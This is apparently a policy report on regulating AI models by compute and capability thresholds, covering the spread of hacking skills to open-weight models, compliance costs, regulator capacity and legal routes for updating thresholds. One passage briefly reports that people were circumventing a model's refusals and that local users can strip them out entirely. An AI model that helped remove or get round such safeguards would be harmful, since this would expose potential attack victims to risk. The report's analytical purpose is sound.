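Some open-weight models are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3, for example, has nearly 3 trillion parameters and needs a large cluster of chips. But capabilities also spread quickly to consumer hardware. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures of performance.

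### Moonshot's attempt to hold back hacking skills

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly a hazard can grow in a model that is already public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. With the extra training, a version of the new model that Moonshot didn't release solved 90.5%. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the training of the public model, which solved 81%.

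The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the skill apparently came from other training, such as in programming, much as Anthropic described with Mythos. A developer can't easily remove a dangerous ability that depends on the same skills customers pay for.

Moonshot's restraint also did little to limit what attackers could download, because the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than Moonshot's weakened model. Voluntary restraint therefore puts a careful company at a disadvantage without removing the danger. A legal floor that bound both companies would avoid this, but both are Chinese, and an American or European law could directly control only what they offer in its own market.

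A moving tier would cover K3.1 Pro for a while. On Raschka's index, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September 2026. Under the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month definition, from September 2027 a new model with the same general ability would no longer count as a frontier model, even though it might still solve 81% of the hacking tasks.

### The falling cost of a given ability

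Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes one of Roodman's examples. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

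Other researchers get very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by only about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write out much more reasoning before they answer.

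Much of this disagreement arises because Zhu's index describes the market as a whole, while Roodman's describes a user who always switches to the cheapest model that works. An attacker can do the same, so Roodman's figure is more relevant to a hazard floor. But none of his five benchmarks measures a dangerous skill. AISI's hacking tests do, and they allow a small direct comparison. On tasks that both models always solved, the cost fell 45-fold, from $12.50 a task with Claude Opus 4.5 to 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later. The drop from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 over four months was much smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12.

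### The coverage gap with measured rates

In the earlier worked example, a tier starting one order of magnitude below the largest training run began to miss dangerous models after about 10 months. Measured figures suggest a range around 10 months, with a serious possibility that the tier would start missing them much sooner.

Prices are a rough proxy for training compute. A model that costs less to run is often smaller and so took less compute to train, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. The table below assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the low end of the historical range. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also puts the growth in Anthropic's total spending on compute at fourfold a year, and OpenAI's at threefold.

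| Basis for the estimate | Yearly fall in the compute a hazard needs | Yearly growth of the largest run | Time until the gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3-fold | 5-fold | 10 months |
| Roodman's cost trend | 13-fold | 4-fold | 7 months |
| Zhu's price index | 2.1-fold | 4-fold | 13 months |

Comparing actual models avoids using prices. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and gives it a general score of 150. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh as much. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. If the top tier had started at a tenth of GPT-5's compute, Kimi K2.5 would have been just below it. The gap would have opened within six months even if the largest training run had stopped growing, compared with about 25 months in the original example.

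A compute threshold based on Grok 4 would have done worse. It would have started at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4.

Extrapolating a yearly rate from an elevenfold drop in compute over six months would be a mistake, because Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. A company that follows others can also save compute by copying their methods and training on their outputs, and that saving doesn't necessarily grow each year. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 update, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the best score among them rose from 142 to 148 in eight months.

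These models are all below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below the American 10^26. A compute filter for a hazard floor would have to start near 10^24 to select them for testing. There also seems to be less time to add a hazard to the floor than the original example implied. Barry's estimate of the lag in hacking, which doesn't depend on compute, is six to seven months.

### From test scores to real attacks

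A high score on a hacking test isn't proof that a model can do damage. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Models can also earn points by an unintended route. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on the model that followed GLM-5.2, reports that the share of points captured on an exploit benchmark by using the flaw the task was about ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the model. A model that finds another way in may still be dangerous, but its score then doesn't measure what the test's designers intended.

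Some benchmarks have also become too easy to separate the best models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym, where the task is to crash a program using a known flaw, but was well behind it on ExploitBench. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. A regulator who relied on CyberGym would have concluded in August 2026 that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5.

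The most concrete evidence of spread comes from an experiment on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and it turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have needed to click only once. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the report to 29 October, less than five months after Xiao and colleagues published Mythos's results on Firefox patches. Together, the experiments show that a model anyone can download has acquired a practical form of the same skill, though they don't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos, because they used different sets of patches.

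In Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help build exploits in a technical setting. Anyone running the model on their own machines can remove its refusals altogether.

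Actual harm shows less sign of rising. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch AI data labelled "cyber incidents flat since Fable 5". This should reassure people who expected an immediate disaster. But it is weak evidence about the longer term, because the strongest closed models had safeguards, the best open ones were months behind, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

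For biology, there are not even test scores for capability. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. There is therefore no basis for assuming that biological skills reach open models after the same four to seven months.

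### Have defences caught up?

Firefox is the best example of defenders using a lead well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. An organisation with the same model but without those methods might have achieved much less.

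The software library curl suggests what success might look like. Its maintainers had reportedly scanned the code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. For this heavily audited program, a capability that caused alarm in April 2026 already looks tolerable. The result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that automated tools for finding flaws can favour defenders. But few programs get as much attention as curl, and the evidence concerns finding flaws, not building exploits.

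Elsewhere, repairs lag behind discoveries. When Anthropic announced Mythos, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Across 21 notable organisations, records of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Each patch also gives attackers a clue, as the Firefox experiments showed, so finding and fixing more flaws helps only if updates reach users before attackers turn the patches into exploits.

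Many organisations can't move that fast. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind. But because attackers can choose their victims, a regulator deciding whether to remove hacking from a hazard floor would have to base the decision on organisations like the hospital.

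Z.ai allowed very little time for preparation, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks is enough to find some of the worst problems, but Anthropic's partners were still working through the flaws found with Mythos months after they received it.

In at least one other area, defences have become less effective. Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that American adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as artificial about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People had several years to learn what artificial images look like, but the images improved faster than people's ability to spot them. Other defences, such as software that labels or traces images, may work better than unaided human judgement.

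## How many models each tier covers and what compliance costs

If defences take years to catch up with a hazard, a permanent floor has to cover more models every year, and someone has to pay to test and safeguard them. Researchers have forecast in some detail how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. Estimates of compliance costs are scarcer, and the most detailed one is for a draft law that the EU later replaced.

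### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning based their April 2025 forecast on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had compute estimates for about 450 of them. A model counts as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a new record on some test, or has clear historical importance. They used the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, because new models take some months to appear in the database.

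They first projected the total compute that the world will spend on AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical rate in the database (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern that had held every year since 2017:

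share of training compute spent on models up to size m = m^k

Here m is a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and k has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, 10% of the compute goes to models below a tenth of the largest run, and the other 90% goes to models above that threshold.

The largest run's share of training compute was the hardest input to predict. It was 46% in the 2020 data (GPT-3) and 15% in the 2022 data (Google's Minerva). Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

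| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | Within one order of magnitude of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

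The 165 models above the EU's line in 2028 and the 15 in the moving tier aren't directly comparable, because the first figure includes every model since 2023 and the second only one year's releases. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26. The moving line therefore covers about a third as many new models as the lower fixed line and a little under half as many as the higher one. The running total still matters for any duty that lasts as long as the model is in use.

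The moving tier stays near 15 because its size doesn't depend on total compute. If models in that tier use on average about 0.32 of the largest run's compute (the geometric mean of a tenth and one), then:

number of models in the tier ≈ 0.9 / (0.32 × largest run's share of all training compute)

A share of 50% gives about 6 models, and a share of 5% gives about 56. The tier grows when many developers train at a similar scale and shrinks when one of them pulls ahead. In Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate were within one order of magnitude of the largest, Grok 3. Without Grok 3, the largest would have been Claude Opus 4, with less than a third of the compute. Eighteen models would then have been within range, so one company's spending can remove a dozen of its rivals' models from a moving tier.

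Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. This is a fairly weak test, because the method's inputs came from the same years. The medians also depend heavily on some of those inputs. If smaller models receive a larger share of compute than the database suggests (k between 0.5 and 0.7), the 2028 median rises from 165 to 359 models above 10^25 and from 81 to 113 above 10^26. The moving tier's interval is also wide, so a regulator that hired staff for 15 models a year might get 6 or 35.

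### Epoch AI's projections and the record since 2025

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected investment in the largest training run and converted it into compute using hardware prices and the length of a run. It then assumed that smaller models would be distributed below that run as they have been historically. Its median projection was 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028.

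The two forecasts roughly agree for the end of 2026, with 24 and 30 models, but for the end of 2027 Kumar and Manning forecast 47 and Epoch AI forecasts 80. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement for 2026 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Epoch's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from 10 models, if investment stalls, to 80, if it booms and spreads to more developers. Epoch's median forecast for 2030 is 11 new models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, with 3 and 56 in its extreme scenarios.

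There is no complete public count to test these forecasts against. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 and 22 more that might be, so the number of known models by mid-2025 was probably between 33 and 55. That is already within Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of the year. The medians also imply 32 new models in 2026, which is consistent with Bertuzzi's report that tens were on their way.

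The forecast for larger models looks too high. Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, released in July 2025, brings the total to three, the bottom of the forecast's interval for that year. Epoch AI's summary, still current in September 2026, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the historical growth rate of about fivefold a year, the record should have been above 3 × 10^27 by then. Companies disclose less than they used to, so a larger model may have gone unreported. But McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 suggests that developers have also found ways to improve their models that take less compute than ever larger runs.

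If so, the estimate of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is probably too high, and complying with a fixed line at 10^26 would cost less than its critics feared.

### Why counts differ

Both forecasts cover only notable models, and models far behind the frontier often aren't notable. When Epoch AI published its projections, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch warns that its projections for models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be too low by a factor of four or more. This undercount matters little for a moving top tier, but it matters a great deal for a hazard floor because the floor is mainly meant to catch models behind the frontier.

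Missing data is a second problem. When a developer doesn't disclose enough to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's line, since the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The method also fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on inference compute. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate at all. Researchers included them because they inferred from the models' quality and the developers' resources that the models must be above the line.

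A regulator has legal powers to ask for the real figure, so it should do better than outside researchers. But it still has to decide what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because R1 is V3 with further training. A law that counted each released variant, or applied to companies that modify other people's models, could easily cover several times as many models.

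The legal count may also be lower because, as Kumar and Manning point out, their figures include Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe or America and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose. For some purposes, the number of developers is more useful than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 companies.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed per-model figures for compliance costs. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, published it during the final negotiations over the Act. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the most demanding version then under discussion, and counts only the additional work the article would require.

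| Item | Model at 10^24 FLOP | Model at 10^25 FLOP | Model at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.41 million |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, the analysis assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on a 10^24 model and a third longer for each additional order of magnitude. External evaluators are assumed to charge $3,000 a day and to need one month for most models and up to three for a model at 10^26. The analysis gives a 10^26 model a 90% chance of failing its first evaluation and needing a second.

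The documentation and quality-management figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which covered high-risk AI systems and predates the rules for general-purpose models. It estimated about €330,000 for a quality-management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation. The Future Society counts the whole amount for every model, but a company would presumably use one quality-management system for all its models, so most of this is a fixed cost per developer. If the 12 companies on Epoch's list each paid the €330,000 once, the total for their 33 models would fall from about €32 million to €25 million.

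The percentages are low because The Future Society compares compliance costs with the full price of buying the chips plus a year's salaries, which comes to €234 million for a 10^25 model. But a company can use the chips again for its next model. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at this scale at $7 million in 2024, and compliance would cost about 15% of that. The share also grows as computing gets cheaper. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold each year, as Epoch AI projects, the same run would cost about $2.5 million in 2028, and compliance would add more than 40%. For a 10^24 model, compliance would by then cost over three times as much as the computing. Compliance costs that are trivial for a frontier laboratory could therefore deter a small company from training a model.

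The only official American estimate in this group is of the reporting burden. It comes from a proposed rule by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on how companies would comply with President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2024). BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) objected that quarterly reports would burden companies and give BIS a great deal of material to review quickly. It asked for reports once or twice a year.

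There appears to be no published estimate of the cost per model of the final EU Act's upper-tier duties, or of the audits and ongoing verification in the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, reports critics' fears about compliance costs but doesn't estimate those costs. It gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, about the same as the Future Society's estimate for complying with the European draft. Neither the Future Society nor BIS estimated the cost of the most expensive safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, or the sales a company loses when it delays or withholds a model.

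### One comparison of three designs

With so few figures, any comparison of total costs has to rely on assumptions. The one below applies to new models in 2028 and multiplies the number of models in each tier by the cost per model. The numbers above 10^25 and 10^26 and in the moving tier come from Kumar and Manning's medians. The rest are assumptions:

- Full duties cost €1.4 million per model, the Future Society's figure for a model at 10^26.
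- The hybrid screens every model above 10^24 that is outside its top tier. Screening costs €100,000, about the price of the simplest external evaluation.
- There are 14 new models between 10^24 and 10^25, the same number as the forecast implies between 10^25 and 10^26. This makes 47 models to screen.
- About one in ten of those 47 has a known dangerous capability, and safeguards for it cost another €1.4 million per model.

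The hybrid then costs (15 × €1.4 million) + (47 × €0.1 million) + (5 × €1.4 million), or about €33 million.

| Design | New models with full duties or safeguards | Models screened | Cost for the year's models | Dangerous models missed outside the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^25 | 48 | 0 | €67 million | about 1 |
| Fixed line at 10^26 | 34 | 0 | €48 million | about 3 |
| Moving line | 15 | 0 | €21 million | about 5 |
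| Hybrid | 20 | 47 | €33 million | none, if the screen works |

The moving line is the cheapest under any assumptions, because a hybrid adds a floor to the same moving line. Whether the hybrid is cheaper than a fixed line depends mostly on how many of the 47 screened models are dangerous. It costs more than the line at 10^26 if at least 16 are dangerous, and more than the line at 10^25 if at least 30 are. The price of screening matters less. With five dangerous models, the hybrid is cheaper than either fixed line until a screen costs about €400,000.

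The one-in-ten share may be far too low for hacking. At the rate in the earlier worked example, a skill that took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would take 1.1 × 10^25 by the end of 2028. Nearly all of the 33 models between the EU's line and the moving tier might then have it. The hybrid would then cost about €72 million, because it would cover almost the same models as the fixed line at 10^25 and add the cost of screening. A hybrid saves money only while most models behind the frontier are harmless, or if the regulator removes hazards from the floor once defences can handle them.

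One in ten could just as easily be too high for a rarer skill, such as practical help with a pathogen. Nobody has published an estimate of this share for any hazard, though one would be more useful to a legislator than another forecast of compute.

If the forecasts miss many smaller models, as Epoch AI warns, both fixed lines and the hybrid become more expensive. The hybrid's cost rises most if the missing models are mainly below 10^25, because the hybrid requires screening them and neither fixed line covers them.

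### Harmless models covered and dangerous models missed

The cheapest design also misses the largest number of dangerous models. On the assumptions above, a hybrid costs about €12 million (roughly $13 million) a year more than a moving line and covers five additional dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk counts as catastrophic at $1 billion in damage. The floor would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of one incident of that size by 1.3 percentage points. For a disaster costing $100 billion, a reduction of about 1 in 8,000 would be enough.

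This calculation favors the floor by assuming that the safeguards work fully, although an attacker might use a foreign model or one whose weights are already public. If half of the dangerous models are outside the law's reach, attackers may switch to those, and the benefit could be much less than half. The calculation also ignores the research and products that people give up because of the rules. But the costs are small enough that even a modest reduction in the expected harm from a large disaster would justify them. Expense is therefore a weak argument against having a floor, but it matters more for deciding who should pay, since a university with a 10^24 model may not have €1 million for evaluations.

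If one in ten of the models behind the moving tier is dangerous, the fixed line at 10^25 also puts about 30 harmless models under full duties in 2028, at a cost of roughly €42 million. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argued that the American threshold could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It also argued that reporting rules would burden open-source projects most, since these often have no single owner to do the reporting. The performance-based thresholds it preferred would exempt harmless large models, but they have the same weakness as any moving line.

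Regulators are already short of staff, and the time they spend on harmless models leaves them less for dangerous ones.

### Staff and testing capacity

The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. These figures, cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, come from a reply to a member of the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has grown a little since Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35. According to the same article, the office has well over 100 responsibilities.

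The safety unit's forty people are too few to repeat the companies' own tests on every 10^25 model. The Future Society assumes five people working for four months on each model, or 20 person-months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models in 2026, which would take 53 people a full year, and 48 in 2028, which would take 80. A moving tier of 15 models would need 25 people, which the unit could just about manage if it did little else.

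In practice, the office mostly reviews what companies send it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page written before those powers began in August 2026, calls technical discussions with developers the first tool of choice. If these fail, the office can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Reviewing takes fewer people than testing, but it depends on what companies are willing to show. In March, an official at the office said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026). The office can now compel the larger developers to share it.

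American capacity is harder to measure and seems weaker. The Commerce Department's CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and says it has stopped publishing its research. Without published tests, it is harder to judge how far dangerous skills have spread, since CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were among the best evidence available.

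The centre may also be losing its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices. In June, the House science committee had advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

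Funding is part of the difficulty. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. That is more than the whole industry would pay under any design in the comparison above, which suggests that the Future Society's figures are low for serious testing. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would instead give the work to the new Under Secretary, with 180 days to write the main regulations and no dedicated budget.

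Under the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, private verifiers would take over much of the testing from the government, and developers would pay for it. The SAFE AI Act draft relies on government evaluators, so it needs a far larger centre than the present one. A hazard floor would add work under any of these bills, because someone has to design and update the screening tests and check the results from developers too small to have a safety team.

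## Who may move a threshold, and how two-part standards have fared elsewhere

Someone with legal authority has to keep changing the thresholds, whoever runs the screening tests. A hybrid has two thresholds, which move in opposite directions. At the rates in the earlier worked example, the start of the top tier should rise fivefold each year, while the screening line for a known hazard should fall to a third of its level. If nobody changed either for two years, the top tier would start 25 times too low and waste developers' money, and the screen would start nine times too high and let dangerous models through.

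*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the dilemma lawmakers face. If they act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed. Acting early is less risky when a threshold is easy to change, because officials can correct a bad first guess. Pistillo and colleagues argue that every compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

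### Four ways to change the number

A legislature can move a threshold by passing a new law, but this can be slow. The EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, although the 2026 amendments took only about eight months. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a statute has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's rule and gives opponents fewer grounds to challenge it in court. But a company that objects to one threshold can lobby over the whole bill.

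American agencies usually move faster than Congress, but an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. If the process took 18 months, the compute needed for a hazard would fall about fivefold in that time, and a screening line based on the original evidence would be about five times too high when it took effect. The agency could allow for this by setting the line at the compute it expects the hazard to need when the rule takes effect.

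An agency can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline. Export controls are already exempt from the usual procedure. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a chip rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and brought into force three days later.

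A scheduled review makes officials look at a threshold but doesn't change it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but leaves the decision to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act's review, held every two years, could lead only to a higher threshold. Much depends on what happens if officials do nothing. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, but the old figure would have stayed in force until the agency acted. A legislature worried about inaction could instead make change the default, for example by halving the screening line every year unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it.

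An automatic formula moves a threshold without anyone having to decide. If the top tier starts at a tenth of the largest training run, it moves as soon as a company reports a larger one. Lobbyists would then focus on the inputs, such as which operations count and whose estimate to use. Because companies increasingly keep their training compute secret, the regulator might have to publish a threshold that developers couldn't check. A formula for the screening line would be harder still, since there is no agreed measure of how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous skill falls.

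| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Exposure to lobbying and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Several months to several years | High between changes | Heavy lobbying, but fewer grounds for a court challenge |
| Agency rule | Several months to several years, or days under export-control law | Fairly high if the agency publishes a proposal first | Lobbying of the agency and the White House; courts can strike the rule down |
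| Scheduled review | Depends on who acts on it | The date is known but the result isn't | Lobbying before each review; lawsuits over missed deadlines |
| Automatic formula | Immediate | The method is known but the future number isn't | Disputes over data; few grounds for challenge if the formula is in a statute |

Regulators can also define a moving tier without a numerical threshold. *Legal Considerations* points to the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States. Any chemical not on the list is "new", and a company needs clearance before making it. An AI regulator could likewise treat a model as frontier until officials understood its capabilities and risks, though it would need a procedure for deciding when they did. A familiar chemical or model can still be dangerous, so this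 kind of top tier, like any other, would need a hazard floor.

### What the EU can leave to the Commission

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can let the European Commission amend or supplement its "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. Only the Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements. In a 2012 case about surveillance of sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that political choices between conflicting interests belong to the legislature.

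Article 51(3) expressly allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52 lets it update the criteria for designating a model. It could use these powers to give dangerous capabilities more weight.

A real hazard floor would go further by imposing safety duties on developers outside the upper tier and removing the link between systemic risk and the "most advanced models" in the Act's definitions. Those are political choices, so the EU would almost certainly need new legislation, as it did to ban systems that generate intimate images without consent.

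It is less clear whether the Commission could replace 10^25 with a formula. A formula is still a threshold, but the Parliament and the Council could object to it only once, rather than each time the number changes. No court has ruled on this.

Guidance is the Commission's quickest tool, but it can't change a number set in the Act. The Act gives no figure for the general-purpose model tier, so the Commission was able to raise its draft test for that tier tenfold without the approval of the Parliament or the Council.

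### What an American agency can define

An American agency can fill in the details of a statute's definition but can't override it. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous term. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now accept an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the statutory term "small electric motor" covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of more than one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. They lost in 2011 because the court deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better, so the manufacturers would have a stronger chance. An AI developer could bring the same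 kind of case over "frontier model" if Congress didn't say who should define it.

Congress can avoid most of this trouble by explicitly telling an agency to define the term and keep the definition current. But permission to update a compute threshold may not include permission to use any other measure. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also look for clear authorisation from Congress before they let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law under which BIS has used a compute threshold for ten years. A new kind of AI then emerges that needs little compute, and BIS adds a capability threshold to cover it. A court inclined towards deregulation might hold that Congress never clearly authorised the addition.

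The hybrid's floor consists of capability thresholds, so it is exposed to this challenge. Congress would be safest naming the hazards in the statute and authorising an agency to add others, choose tests for them and move the compute screen in either direction. The Constitution also requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court kept this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, and a floor with a stated safety purpose should pass it.

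### The AI Diffusion Rule's moving line

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, tied an AI control to the progress of other models. It came out in the last week of the Biden administration and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with an exception for trusted companies and destinations. It did not control open-weight models.

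Closed models above 10^26 could still escape the control if they were no better than what anyone could already download. In symbols:

control line = the larger of 10^26 and C

C is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the most capable open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that a hostile government would have no incentive to steal a closed model weaker than one it could get for free.

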